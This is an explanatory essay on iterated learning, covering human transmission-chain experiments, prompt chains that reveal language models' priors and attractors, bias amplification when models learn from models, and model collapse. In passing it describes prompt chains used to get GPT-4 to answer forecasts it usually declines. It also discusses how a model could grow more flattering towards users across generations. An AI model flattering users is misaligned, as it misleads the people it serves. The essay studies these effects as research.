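For the 27 pictures, a holistic language requires a learner to memorise 27 words. A compositional language requires nine parts, three each for colour, shape and movement, and a rule for combining them. A degenerate language requires only one word, so it is the best of the three if ease of learning is all that counts.

A chain can reach such a language even though nobody in it is trying to simplify anything:

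1. The first learner studies 14 random words and has no way to work out the other 13. The learner also forgets some of the 14, and fills the gaps partly by reusing words that he or she remembers. In the four chains, the 27 original words fell to 17, 17, 24 and 23 after a single generation.
2. A word that covers more pictures is more likely to reach the next learner. With 14 of the 27 pictures in the training set, a word for just one picture has a 48 per cent chance of being left out. A word for two pictures has a 22 per cent chance, and a word for nine pictures has a chance of about one in 6,500.
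3. Some ways of reusing a word are easier to learn than others. If "poi" covers every spiralling picture, a learner who sees a few examples can also name the spirals that were missing from the training set. If "poi" covers a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square, the learner has to memorise both.
4. When two pictures come to share a word, later learners have no way of knowing that the pictures once had different words. Nobody in the chain needs to tell the pictures apart, so nothing encourages a learner to invent a new distinction.

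A chain can lose its distinctions in stages. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes how languages in these experiments pass through increasingly stable stages, such as one in which a few words divide the pictures into orderly groups. The chain that ended with two words had almost reached the degenerate language, since one word covered all but one of the pictures.

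### Removing ambiguous words

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues changed only the training set. Whenever a word applied to several pictures, they kept one of those pictures at random and removed the others. The participants had the same instructions as before and did not know that pictures had been removed.

The filter makes orderly but ambiguous languages hard to pass on. Suppose one participant uses "poi" for all nine spiralling pictures. The next participant sees "poi" with just one of them, perhaps a blue spiralling square, and cannot tell whether the word refers to the colour, the shape, the movement or only that picture. The nine pictures then tend to lose their shared name.

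The four filtered chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 different words out of a possible 27, so they kept far more distinctions than the unfiltered chains. They also became easier to learn, as error fell by an average of 0.43. In one chain, the words developed three parts, for colour, shape and movement, with a single exception. This structure appeared by the sixth generation and lasted until the end, although some of the parts changed.

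The two experiments used the same pictures and similar participants, who presumably had much the same priors. The filter was enough to change the kind of language that emerged, although no participant was aware of it. Filtering is a form of selection, which the theorem excludes. Someone who saw only the unfiltered chains would conclude that people are biased towards ambiguous words, while the filtered chains alone might suggest a bias towards words built from parts.

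The effect of the filter also depends on the learners. *Systematicity, but not Compositionality* repeated both versions of the experiment with children and adults. Both groups developed orderly, ambiguous languages without the filter, but only the adults developed compositional languages with it. The filter made ambiguity harder to transmit, but learners still had to find another kind of structure.

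### When people also have to communicate

Outside the laboratory, nobody removes ambiguous words from the sentences that children hear, but ambiguity can prevent people from understanding each other. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) tested whether a need to communicate would have the same effect as filtering out ambiguous words.

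In this experiment, each generation was a pair of people who learned the same language and then used it in a game. Each picture in the game showed one of three shapes in one of four textures. One player, the director, typed a word for a picture, and the other, the matcher, tried to pick that picture out of several. They alternated roles. The last word one of them used for each picture became training data for the next pair.

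These chains produced compositional languages, in which one part of each word named the shape and the other named the texture. To check whether the game alone was responsible, the researchers also had some pairs play together for the whole experiment, with no new learners. The random words these pairs started with hardly changed.

If a word fits several of the pictures on display, the matcher has to guess, so the director has a reason to choose a more specific word. This keeps in use distinctions that would disappear in a chain without communication, and the next pair learns them. But a new pair cannot memorise a full set of random words from limited training, so it tends to lose or alter words that follow no pattern. Compositional words survive because they distinguish the pictures and a learner can work out the ones that were missing from training. A pair that stays together has already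 learned its random words and has no reason to replace them.

Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, had separated the same influences in a simulation. Their simulated world has four meanings and four possible words, so 256 languages are possible. Only four of these are degenerate and four are compositional. The learners' prior favours languages with short descriptions, so it gives each degenerate language a higher probability than each compositional one, and each compositional language a higher probability than each holistic one.

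In each round, a simulated speaker has to distinguish one meaning from two others. The model multiplies the chance of using a word by (1/a)^γ, where a is the number of these three meanings that the word fits, and then rescales the chances of all four words to add up to 1. The number γ (gamma) sets how strongly speakers avoid ambiguity. When γ is 0, speakers of a degenerate language use its only word 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are errors. When γ is 3, they use it only about 41 per cent of the time and otherwise use one of the other three, so the listener hears much less consistent evidence for the degenerate language.

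| New learners in each generation | Speakers avoid ambiguity | Languages that dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Degenerate |
| No | Yes | Holistic |
| Yes | Yes | Compositional |

Even without communication, the simulated chains produced degenerate languages more often than the prior alone would predict. When speakers avoided ambiguity, the chains ended with languages that were improbable under the prior. The prior still influenced which of these languages emerged, because compositional languages are the most probable of those with a separate word for every meaning.

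Pressure to simplify can also arise within a single generation. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four people communicate in changing pairs about a growing number of meanings. The groups developed compositional languages even though nobody new joined. With several partners and new things to name, people could no longer rely on memorising one partner's random words, so a regular system helped them.

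### Is it a preference for simplicity, or for English?

The participants in these experiments already spoke at least one language, and they might have produced compositional words because their own languages work that way. The theorem allows for this, since a prior can come from experience. But this explanation would undermine the claim that the chains reveal something general about how people learn.

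Kirby and colleagues answered in 2008 that speakers of the same languages had produced ambiguous words in one experiment and compositional words in the other, so copying their native language could not be the whole explanation. Native language may still have had an effect, because the participants may have used what they knew about word structure only when the filter made it useful. In the 2015 study, the researchers also simulated learners who had only a general preference for languages with short descriptions, and the simulation reproduced the main results. That preference is enough to explain those results, but the simulation doesn't show that the human participants had it.

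Other chains suggest that the tendency to simplify extends beyond language. Kirby describes an experiment in which participants copied an abstract drawing, either while looking at it or from memory. Both kinds of chain accumulated errors, but only the drawings made from memory became simpler, which the researchers measured by how far a computer could compress the scanned images. The simplification must therefore have come from storing and recalling the drawing.

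In another experiment, participants watched 60 sequences of 12 coloured lights and repeated each one immediately. Nothing in the instructions suggested that the sequences were related. As the sequences passed down the chain, they came to share recognisable chunks, and later participants found them easier to repeat. New participants who were then given some of the final sequences did better with a set from a single chain than with a mixture from different chains, so the shared chunks were making the sequences easier to remember.

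These experiments make a general preference for simplicity more plausible. But none of them first measured how strongly individual participants preferred one drawing, sequence or language over another and then checked whether the chains ended in matching proportions. The experiment with rising and falling lines comes closest, because researchers had evidence of the bias before they ran the chains.

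### How little the chains reveal about values

None of the experiments above asked people to pass on a moral judgement or a rule about how to treat others. Kalish and colleagues suggest that social norms also come to match people's biases, as Griffiths and Kalish had proposed, but their test used only bars on a screen.

Chains on social stereotypes come somewhat closer to values. Psychologists taught participants which personality traits belonged to which invented aliens, then taught the next person whatever each participant remembered. The traits were random at first, but over the generations the descriptions became simpler, and aliens that looked alike came to share traits. The participants had created stereotypes without intending to, much as participants in the language experiments had created words for all spiralling objects. The results are evidence about how people remember information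 about groups, but they don't show what people think is right.

A better test would survey people's moral judgements, teach the first person in each chain a different set, and check whether later participants returned to the judgements first surveyed. The instructions would matter a great deal. Participants asked to reproduce what they had learned would be doing the same kind of task as the language learners, while those asked for their own opinion could return to their prior in the first generation, whatever they had been taught.

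Differences between participants would also be harder to ignore with moral questions. Nearly everyone seems to favour rising lines, but people disagree about many values, and those with the firmest views could dominate the chain.

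## Chains of prompts that reveal a language model's defaults

A researcher can run a chain on a language model without training the model. Each call contains only a fixed instruction and the previous call's output. Since the weights never change and the model keeps no memory between calls, every learner in the chain has the same prior. The theorem requires this shared prior, which chains of human participants can only approximate.

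### Measuring what GPT-4 expects

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to measure the priors of OpenAI's GPT-4. To find out how long it expects men to live, they repeated three steps:

1. The prompt gives the age of a random man and asks GPT-4 to predict the age he will reach.
2. A program draws a number at random between 1 and the predicted age, as if someone had met the man at an arbitrary moment in his life.
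3. That number becomes the age in the next prompt, which describes a new man.

If GPT-4 is told that a man is 40, it might predict that he will live to 78. The program might then use that prediction to draw a new age, 61, for which GPT-4 might predict a lifespan of 82. GPT-4's predictions are the hypotheses, and the ages the program draws are the data. If GPT-4 behaves as a sampling learner, its predictions late in the chain are random draws from its prior for male lifespans, whatever the starting age.

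Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 1, so that the model drew each token according to its own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, it would always pick the most probable token, which would bring it closer to a maximising learner.

Besides lifespans, the everyday quantities were film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. Psychologists had already run the same chains with people, and GPT-4's most common answers matched people's on all six quantities. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the distributions by eye, because the human data were available only as published graphs. The clearest difference was in the pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, apparently because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's predictions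 were more realistic. The researchers estimated that the lifespan chains converged after two rounds, but that the chains for film takings took 11 of the 12 rounds.

Zhu and Griffiths also used chains to measure how strongly GPT-4 expects a protein to switch a gene on or off, then tested whether that prior could predict its answers to new questions about proteins and genes. For proteins that switch genes on, predictions from the measured prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the measured prior's typical error was slightly larger. The chains had therefore picked up something real about GPT-4's judgements, but it added little to the predictions.

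The method can also get answers to questions that a model usually declines. GPT-4 usually declined to forecast sensitive or speculative events, so the prompts gave it a year for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, and asked when the later one would happen. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These figures depend on an assumption about how the two dates are related. The program drew the earlier date at random from the years between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer, with each year equally likely, but GPT-4's answers may reflect a different relationship.

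### False priors

GPT-4's chains on coin flips mostly ended near all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths saw a match with human chains, but the human chains they used for comparison were Reali and Griffiths's chains on invented names. Reali and Griffiths's human chains on coin flips mostly moved towards an even split.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a model has no prior about coins and copies the proportion of heads it sees. After three heads in ten flips, it predicts 30 in 100, and the program flips a coin with a 30 per cent chance of heads ten more times. The count varies by chance from round to round until all ten flips land the same way. The model then predicts 100 heads or none, and every later round gives the same result. Copying doesn't change the average proportion of heads across chains, so 30 per cent of the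 chains that start with three heads end at all heads. Someone who took these end points for the model's prior would conclude that it favours completely biased coins.

As a remedy, Cui and Yu propose varying the starting point, which should not affect where a chain of sampling learners ends up. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, as the share of its chains that ended at all heads rose with the starting number of heads, much as copying predicts. Two Claude models ended around an even split from every start. GPT-4o ended at all heads wherever it began, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck at only one extreme. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result remains ambiguous. The evidence on lifespans is stronger, because all six models they tested reached similar distributions from different starting ages, and a model that merely fitted the data would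 have predicted that each man was about to die.

Passing the test does not prove that a model samples. The influence of the starting point disappeared in GPT-4o's chains, but they did not reveal any sensible belief about coins. That influence also disappears in most chains of maximising learners in the dialect example.

Convergence is also hard to interpret if a model's answers contradict each other. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) built chains in which a model repeatedly revises one part of a description, such as a cat's age or breed, given the other parts. The answers can change with the order in which the prompt lists the facts, and then no single set of probabilities fits them all. Choi and colleagues point out that the chain still has exactly one stationary distribution, as long as every answer has a nonzero probability. That distribution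 is a compromise between the conflicting answers, so convergence alone is not evidence that the model had a coherent prior.

### Attractors in retold texts

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked only where texts end up after many model calls, without assuming that models have priors. They passed 20 texts by human writers through chains of 50 calls, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran each combination of text, model and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At every step, automatic tools scored the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), the positivity of its tone, its difficulty in years of schooling, and its length.

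An attractor, in their sense, is a value that texts approach from many different starting points. To estimate one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final score = I + s × initial score

If the slope s is 0, every text ends with the same score. If s is 1 and the intercept I is 0, every text keeps its initial score. For slopes between 0 and 1, the researchers assume that each further run of 50 steps would change the score by the same rule, so the score approaches I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, the share of the remaining distance to that position that the score covers in each run.

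As an example with made-up numbers, let I be 0.3 and s be 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 steps, 0.34 after 100 and 0.44 after 150.

The formula gives an attractor's position even when the pull is very weak. At a strength of 0.05, a text covers only a twentieth of the distance to the attractor in 50 steps, so the estimate is mostly extrapolation. Also, a straight line can have only one attractor, but the positivity of texts from two Llama models split into two clusters. In that case, the estimated position may fall between the clusters, where few texts end up.

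Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the strengths differed:

- Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors. "Continue" had the strongest pull and "rephrase" the weakest.
- Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and fell quickly to near zero.
- Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than three of the other models. Positions varied too: texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

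The output of a single call was often a poor predictor of the rest of the chain. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

Perez and colleagues also compared two of the models before and after the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions. Fine-tuning strengthened the pull away from toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty. At least some of what a chain reveals therefore comes from how developers trained the model, and a model trained differently could have different defaults.

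### Settled tone, unsettled wording

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, studied exact wording instead of tone. They had models rephrase the first sentences of books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in succession, or translate them into another language and back.

The chains soon fell into a loop when the models always output the most probable token. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." Under this setting, the same input always gives essentially the same output, so once a sentence recurs, everything after it does too.

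Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 kept the chains changing. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences per chain, depending on the type of text. In the last 50 rounds, 66 to 76 per cent of the chains still produced at least one new sentence, and only 5 to 11 per cent produced three or fewer different sentences. Most chains kept returning to about ten sentences, with others appearing in between. Geng and colleagues concluded that the chains had not reached a stationary distribution after 500 rounds.

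This is compatible with the attractors that Perez and colleagues found. Geng and colleagues counted any change of wording as a new sentence, and a chain can keep rewording a sentence long after its tone has settled. Temperature may even push the two measures in opposite directions. A higher temperature generally gives more varied wording, but in the Llama3-8B experiments by Perez and colleagues it also strengthened the attractors when the instruction was to rephrase or take inspiration. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a restrictive instruction less constraining. A higher temperature did not strengthen the attractors when the instruction was "continue", which restricts the model little to begin with.

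The starting text affects wording more than it affects a property with a strong attractor, such as toxicity. Longer first sentences usually led to more variants, presumably because they offer more to reword. The correlation between length and number of variants was 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini with sampling on sentences from books, but close to zero for some models on film scripts. Alternating between instructions also produced more variants, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that translation chains distorted information faster when they involved more languages and models.

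### Political arguments and moral disgust

Political and moral content is closer to values than tone and wording are. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed such content through chains of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent.

Ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start of the chains, and nearly all were close to 4.4 by the end. A text that set out three views on data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average, and its acknowledgement that every option has drawbacks survived in 59 per cent of the chains. Some of this loss may come from shortening alone, because the instruction to share the important parts encourages summarizing. A news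 article in the same series of experiments shrank from 195 words to about 50.

On housing and free speech at universities, Gemini showed almost no preference for either side. After 100 steps, the texts retained 19 per cent of the key ideas in arguments for the proposals and 20 per cent of those in arguments against. Persuasiveness made more difference, with strong arguments keeping 25 per cent of their key ideas and weak ones 14 per cent. This gap mostly disappeared when each argument went through a chain on its own. A chain can therefore reduce the range of ideas in a debate without favouring the left or right.

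The contrast was sharper for emotions. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each with a different emotion. Anger was still the main emotion at the end of 94 per cent of the chains that began with it, and anxiety at the end of 96 per cent. Moral disgust survived in only 4 per cent, and most of the posts that began with it became hopeful. These results don't necessarily mean that Gemini avoids passing on moral condemnation.

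But one more call, with a different instruction, changed the anxious posts far more than the previous 100 calls had. When Gemini had to share the final text with a human reader instead of another AI, the proportion of anxious posts fell from 96 to 27 per cent, and most of the rest became hopeful. Each figure describes how the model behaves with a particular instruction and intended reader, so neither is its general default.

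*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier telephone game, in which the prompt told models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible." The paper reports a rerun without that phrase and attributes the high accuracy of the original chains to the prompt. Small changes of phrasing may matter less. Perez and colleagues found similar attractors after rewording their three instructions, so what the instruction asks for seems to matter most.

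### From retelling to choosing

A model may soften condemnation when it retells a post but still judge the same conduct harshly when asked for a verdict. Similarly, a model may state values that it doesn't act on. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six, and they persisted in a run of 101 rounds. The models also tested drafts, selected among them and left notes for the next round, so this was not a pure prompt chain. Every run began with an empty prompt, so the experiment could not show whether a model would return to honesty from a prompt that rejected it. Stroganov notes that the results concern what the prompts state, not how the models act.

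Evidence on moral choices suggests that models may not always have a stable ranking of values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for many pairs of violations. Often no ranking fitted the answers, even allowing for some random error. For example, a model might judge disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than cruelty, and cruelty worse than disloyalty. A chain built from such answers could still converge, for the reason Choi and colleagues give, and its end point would look like a ranking the model does not have.

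Adapting Zhu and Griffiths's method to moral questions would take some care. Researchers could tell the model that seven people in ten approved of breaking a promise and ask it how many of the next hundred would. But the chain would measure what the model expects of people, which may differ from what it would do itself. To test the model's own choices more directly, researchers could show it a record of earlier decisions, ask it to decide new cases, and use those decisions as the next record. They could start some chains from records that reflect opposite values and compare the results with the model's choices when it sees no record.

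## Bias amplification in language models: the 2024 theory and its tests

Prompt chains can measure a model's defaults, but they don't show what happens to those defaults as models keep learning from other models. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued that a chain of language models behaves like a chain of maximising learners. If so, a slight bias in the prior should grow until it crowds out the alternatives, unless some form of selection prevents it. They tested this in three experiments, only the last of which changed a model's weights.

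### Three phases and a proposition

Ren and colleagues divide each generation into three phases:

1. In the imitation phase, a new learner starts from the prior and updates it on examples from its predecessor.
2. In the interaction phase, the learner applies what it has learned to a task, which rules out some hypotheses.
3. In the transmission phase, the learner picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and uses it to generate examples for the next learner.

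Interaction is a form of selection, such as the communication game in Kirby's experiments with pairs of players. For language models, Ren and colleagues count any step that filters, ranks or corrects outputs as interaction.

The theory's central proposition is that if learners share a prior and the chain runs long enough, they all become certain of a single hypothesis. This hypothesis is a local peak of the prior among the hypotheses that interaction allows, meaning that it is more probable than its neighbours, though a more distant hypothesis may be more probable still.

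Ren and colleagues prove this by matching imitation and transmission to the two steps of the EM algorithm. The core of the argument is short. A maximising learner who sees m examples picks the hypothesis h with the highest value of:

(1/m) × ln P(h) + the average of ln P(d | h) over the m examples

If the examples represent the teacher's hypothesis perfectly, that hypothesis has the highest average. The learner will therefore replace it only with one that has a higher prior probability, so the prior probability of the current hypothesis cannot fall from one generation to the next.

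The factor 1/m reduces the prior's influence as the number of examples grows. When the hypotheses form a smooth range, each generation moves toward hypotheses with higher prior probability, and more examples make the move smaller. When there are only a few distinct hypotheses, the chain may not move at all. In the dialect example, if a speaker of B produces a perfectly representative sample of four "couches" and one "sofa", the sample favours B by 64 to 1, while a prior of 0.6 favours A by only 1.5 to 1, so the learner and all later learners adopt B.

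When samples vary by chance, the chain keeps switching between A and B, so the proposition is only a rough guide then. In a conference poster, Ren and colleagues say that the chain ends at the allowed hypothesis with the highest prior, but the proof establishes only that it ends at a local peak.

### Treating a prompt as evidence

To apply this to language models, Ren and colleagues needed to show that a model learns like a maximising learner. They started with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model will continue with "Polish".

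Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced this ability to pretraining. To predict the next word of a biography, a model has to work out that the text is a biography. It can use the same skill to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. If "concept" stands for that common pattern, then:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), added up over all concepts

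As examples accumulate, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially relative to the right one. Xie and colleagues proved this for an idealised model that has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly. They also assumed that the text comes from a particular kind of random process and that the right concept is clearly distinguishable from the others. Small networks they trained on artificial text of this kind learned from prompts and did better with more and longer examples.

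Ren and colleagues build on this result. If one hypothesis dominates the posterior, generating text from the whole posterior is the same as picking the most probable hypothesis and generating from it. A model that reads its predecessor's examples and writes more of them would therefore be a maximising learner.

This is in tension with the first proposition. One hypothesis dominates only when there are many examples, and it is then almost always the one that produced them, whatever its prior. The model therefore copies its predecessor, and the chain changes little from one generation to the next. With few examples the prior matters more, but several hypotheses remain plausible and the output reflects all of them. Such a model behaves like a sampling learner, so its chain would reach the prior without exaggerating it. Amplification usually requires something else that makes the model choose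 a single hypothesis, such as a low temperature or an instruction to write down one rule.

Researchers also dispute whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test based on data whose order doesn't matter. For example, a model sees results for 50 patients and predicts the next one. If it first invents more patients, its average prediction should stay the same, because invented patients contain no new information. With yes-or-no outcomes, most models passed after inventing 25 outcomes, but failures became more frequent after 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. A chain of models learns from this kind of invented data, so it could drift for reasons unrelated to the prior.

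Other departures from Bayes' rule might strengthen the prior's influence. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that models' updates resembled Bayesian ones but gave older evidence less weight. In a chain, this discounting could have the same effect as a narrower bottleneck, because the learner would have less evidence to weigh against its prior.

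Newer models come closer to the ideal when they reason step by step before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over invented classes of protein, the probabilities of various measurements, and some results. None of the models reliably calculated the posterior without reasoning, but recent open models were nearly exact on the simpler problems when they reasoned first. Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior, so this doesn't show that the models have a coherent prior of their own. However, in a game of Twenty Questions, which relied on the model's own judgements, the best reasoning model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

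### A planted bias in a rule-finding task

In the first experiment by Ren and colleagues, a model had to work out which objects switch on a light. Suppose the light is off with object B alone, on with A, B and C together, and "undetermined" with B and C. The model should infer that A switches the light on, B does not, and C's role is unclear. The model then generated new examples from its rule, and the next generation inferred a rule from those.

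With five objects and three possible roles for each, there are 243 possible rules. The researchers calculated the probability of each rule from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. Over the generations, nearly all the probability moved to a single rule, and it moved faster at lower temperatures.

Ren and colleagues introduced a known bias to test whether the chain would amplify it. They renamed the last object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions, such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment." The sentence was unrelated to the light, but it made the models more likely to give the screen the role "off". They varied the sentence's wording and position to produce six strengths of bias.

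The probability of "off" generally grew over the generations, and grew faster when the planted bias was stronger. The examples limited the bias more when four of the objects switched on the light than when only one did. With the weaker evidence of one object, "off" became almost certain at five of the six bias strengths.

This fits the theory, but the planted sentence stayed in the instructions throughout the chain. Every learner therefore started with the bias, as the proposition requires. The experiment did not test a bias that only the first learner had.

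Ren and colleagues then added an interaction phase. Each chain began with eight examples that fitted two rules equally well, and the rules differed only in the role of the screen. In one version, self-refinement, the model checked whether its rule explained the eight examples and revised it if necessary. In the other, an external program did the checking. The table gives the results for the final generation. "Both" is the share of final rules that explained all eight examples and also had the screen "off".

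| Model | Procedure | Examples explained, out of 8 | Screen "off" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | Imitation only | 4.8 | 70% | 15% |
| | Self-refinement | 7.0 | 40% | 20% |
| | External checker | 7.7 | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (newer) | Imitation only | 5.6 | 80% | 0% |
| | Self-refinement | 6.6 | 95% | 35% |
| | External checker | 7.4 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Imitation only | 6.4 | 90% | 30% |
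| | Self-refinement | 7.0 | 60% | 15% |
| | External checker | 7.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Imitation only | 5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| | External checker | 6.5 | 30% | 30% |

Mixtral has no result for self-refinement because it failed to follow the instructions. In the other models, unchecked rules drifted away from the original evidence, and the external checker corrected most of this drift. But the checker never reduced the planted bias, because a rule could explain all eight examples with the screen either "off" or in its other role. The researchers wanted the bias to prevail here, but a check for accuracy would not have helped if they had wanted to remove it.

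### Acronyms that become common words

The second experiment had no explicit rule. The model saw 20 acronyms with their expansions, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next generation. Ren and colleagues counted how many of the acronyms were also common words, defined as the 60,000 most frequent in a large collection of American English. Earlier research had found that language models favour frequent words.

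In one version, each generation learned directly from the previous generation's output. In another, a filter passed on only acronyms that were not common words.

| Common words at the start | At the end, imitation only | At the end, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |
| 30% | 93% | 45% |
| 40% | 98% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

Common words came to dominate in four of the five unfiltered conditions and became more frequent in the fifth. The filter limited their spread, though less than Ren and colleagues suggest when they write that it brought the share of common words below its starting level. That happened in only one of the five conditions.

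The growth does not show that the chain exaggerated the models' bias. Suppose a model given no examples would choose common words 95 per cent of the time. A chain of sampling learners that started at 20 per cent would also climb to 95, by converging to the learners' prior. To distinguish this from exaggeration, researchers would need to measure how often each model chooses common words without examples and check whether the chain goes beyond that level.

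### Longer answers: the prior or the judge?

The third experiment most closely resembles how developers train models. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with on-policy DPO, in which the model being trained writes the candidate answers. In each round, another language model ranked the answers by helpfulness. The top and bottom answers became the training pair, and the updated model wrote the answers for the next round.

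The answers became much longer than those of the model before DPO, and longer than those of a comparison model trained without repeating this loop. GPT-4 also preferred them more often to the original model's answers. Ren and colleagues then told the judge that it was "a laconic agent" that preferred concise answers. The answers grew longer more slowly, and GPT-4 still rated them highly. A stronger demand for brevity made the answers less helpful.

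Ren and colleagues interpret the growth as the model amplifying its own preference for long answers, while the judge's new instruction rules out the longest. But the experiment departs from their proposition in two ways. It is a continued chain, so the learners do not share a prior, and the judge ranks answers instead of just removing unacceptable ones. A ranking can push the model in some direction even when every answer is acceptable.

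The judge could therefore have caused the growth by itself. A model that initially prefers short answers might give long ones only 20 per cent of the time. If a judge's preference for length multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.5 in each round, long answers would make up about 65 per cent of the total after five rounds and 94 per cent after ten. With a judge that had no preference for length, the share would stay at 20 per cent.

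The evidence that Ren and colleagues cite for a length bias comes from a paper on correcting automatic evaluators, which suggests that the judge is at least part of the cause. The effect of the laconic instruction also suggests this, because the instruction changed only what the judge preferred. The model may still contribute, since a judge that prefers brevity could also suppress a preference for length that the model already had.

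DPO itself is another possible cause. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which concluded that DPO tends to strengthen preferences already present in the pretrained model. A more informative experiment would run the same loop with a judge that compares only answers of equal length. If the answers still grew longer, the judge's preference for length could not be the cause.

Predictions about values depend on whether a model's prior or the judge causes the drift. If a model becomes more flattering because of its prior, a developer could expect the trait to grow even when models only copy each other's answers. If the judge is the cause, the trait should stop growing when the developer replaces the judge, and a different judge could make the same starting model less flattering.

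### Which biases can grow

Ren and colleagues write that iterated learning is "guaranteed" to amplify the bias in the prior, but this guarantee does not cover everything the first model in a chain happens to do. In their proposition, the end point depends on the shared prior and on what interaction allows. The first model's output can affect which local peak the chain reaches, but it cannot create a new peak.

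Suppose a developer trains one model to flatter its users, and every later generation starts from a base model that rarely flatters. The flattery is then in the training data but not in the shared prior, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to grow. With a limited bottleneck it should usually fade, as implanted traits mostly did in later experiments. The theory would predict growth if the base model already tended to flatter.

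Even when learners share several leanings, those leanings cannot all grow, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose that when honesty conflicts with kindness, a model chooses a blunt answer 45 per cent of the time, a gentle one 35 per cent and an evasive one 20 per cent. If the chain settles on blunt answers, later models lose the gentle answers as well as the evasive ones. Ren and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest stopping the chain early or adding examples of the answers that are disappearing.

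The guarantee also depends on how similar the learners are. Ren and colleagues ran some chains that mixed GPT-3.5 with Claude 3 and saw the same trends, but the models probably shared the relevant biases, such as a preference for common words. Models from different developers may differ more in their values, and those with the strongest priors could then dominate the chain, as in the simulations by Navarro and colleagues.

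In a continued chain, the first model's flattery would become part of the second generation's prior, even if the original base model rarely flattered. The trait might then grow or fade depending on how each round of training changes the weights, and the proposition does not determine which.

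## Ten generations of self-trained language

Guo and colleagues retrained two language models on the models' own ordinary writing for ten generations, with no planted bias. They measured grammar and vocabulary instead of values, but their results show what kind of content a chain loses first. The results are also relevant to whether a chain loses content through a pull towards the learners' prior or by chance.

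### Losing a rare word by chance

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. It describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare content, and a late stage, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. In the paper's language experiment, OPT-125m, a small Meta model, rewrote a set of Wikipedia articles in blocks of 64 tokens, and the next generation trained on the result. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks on architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

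Collapse is partly due to chance, since a finite sample can miss something rare. Shumailov and colleagues trace the rest to the learner, which may be too simple for the data or may train in a way that favours some solutions over others. Unlimited data would remove the sampling error but not the errors that come from the learner. Iterated learning theory is mainly about how the learner's own biases affect every generation.

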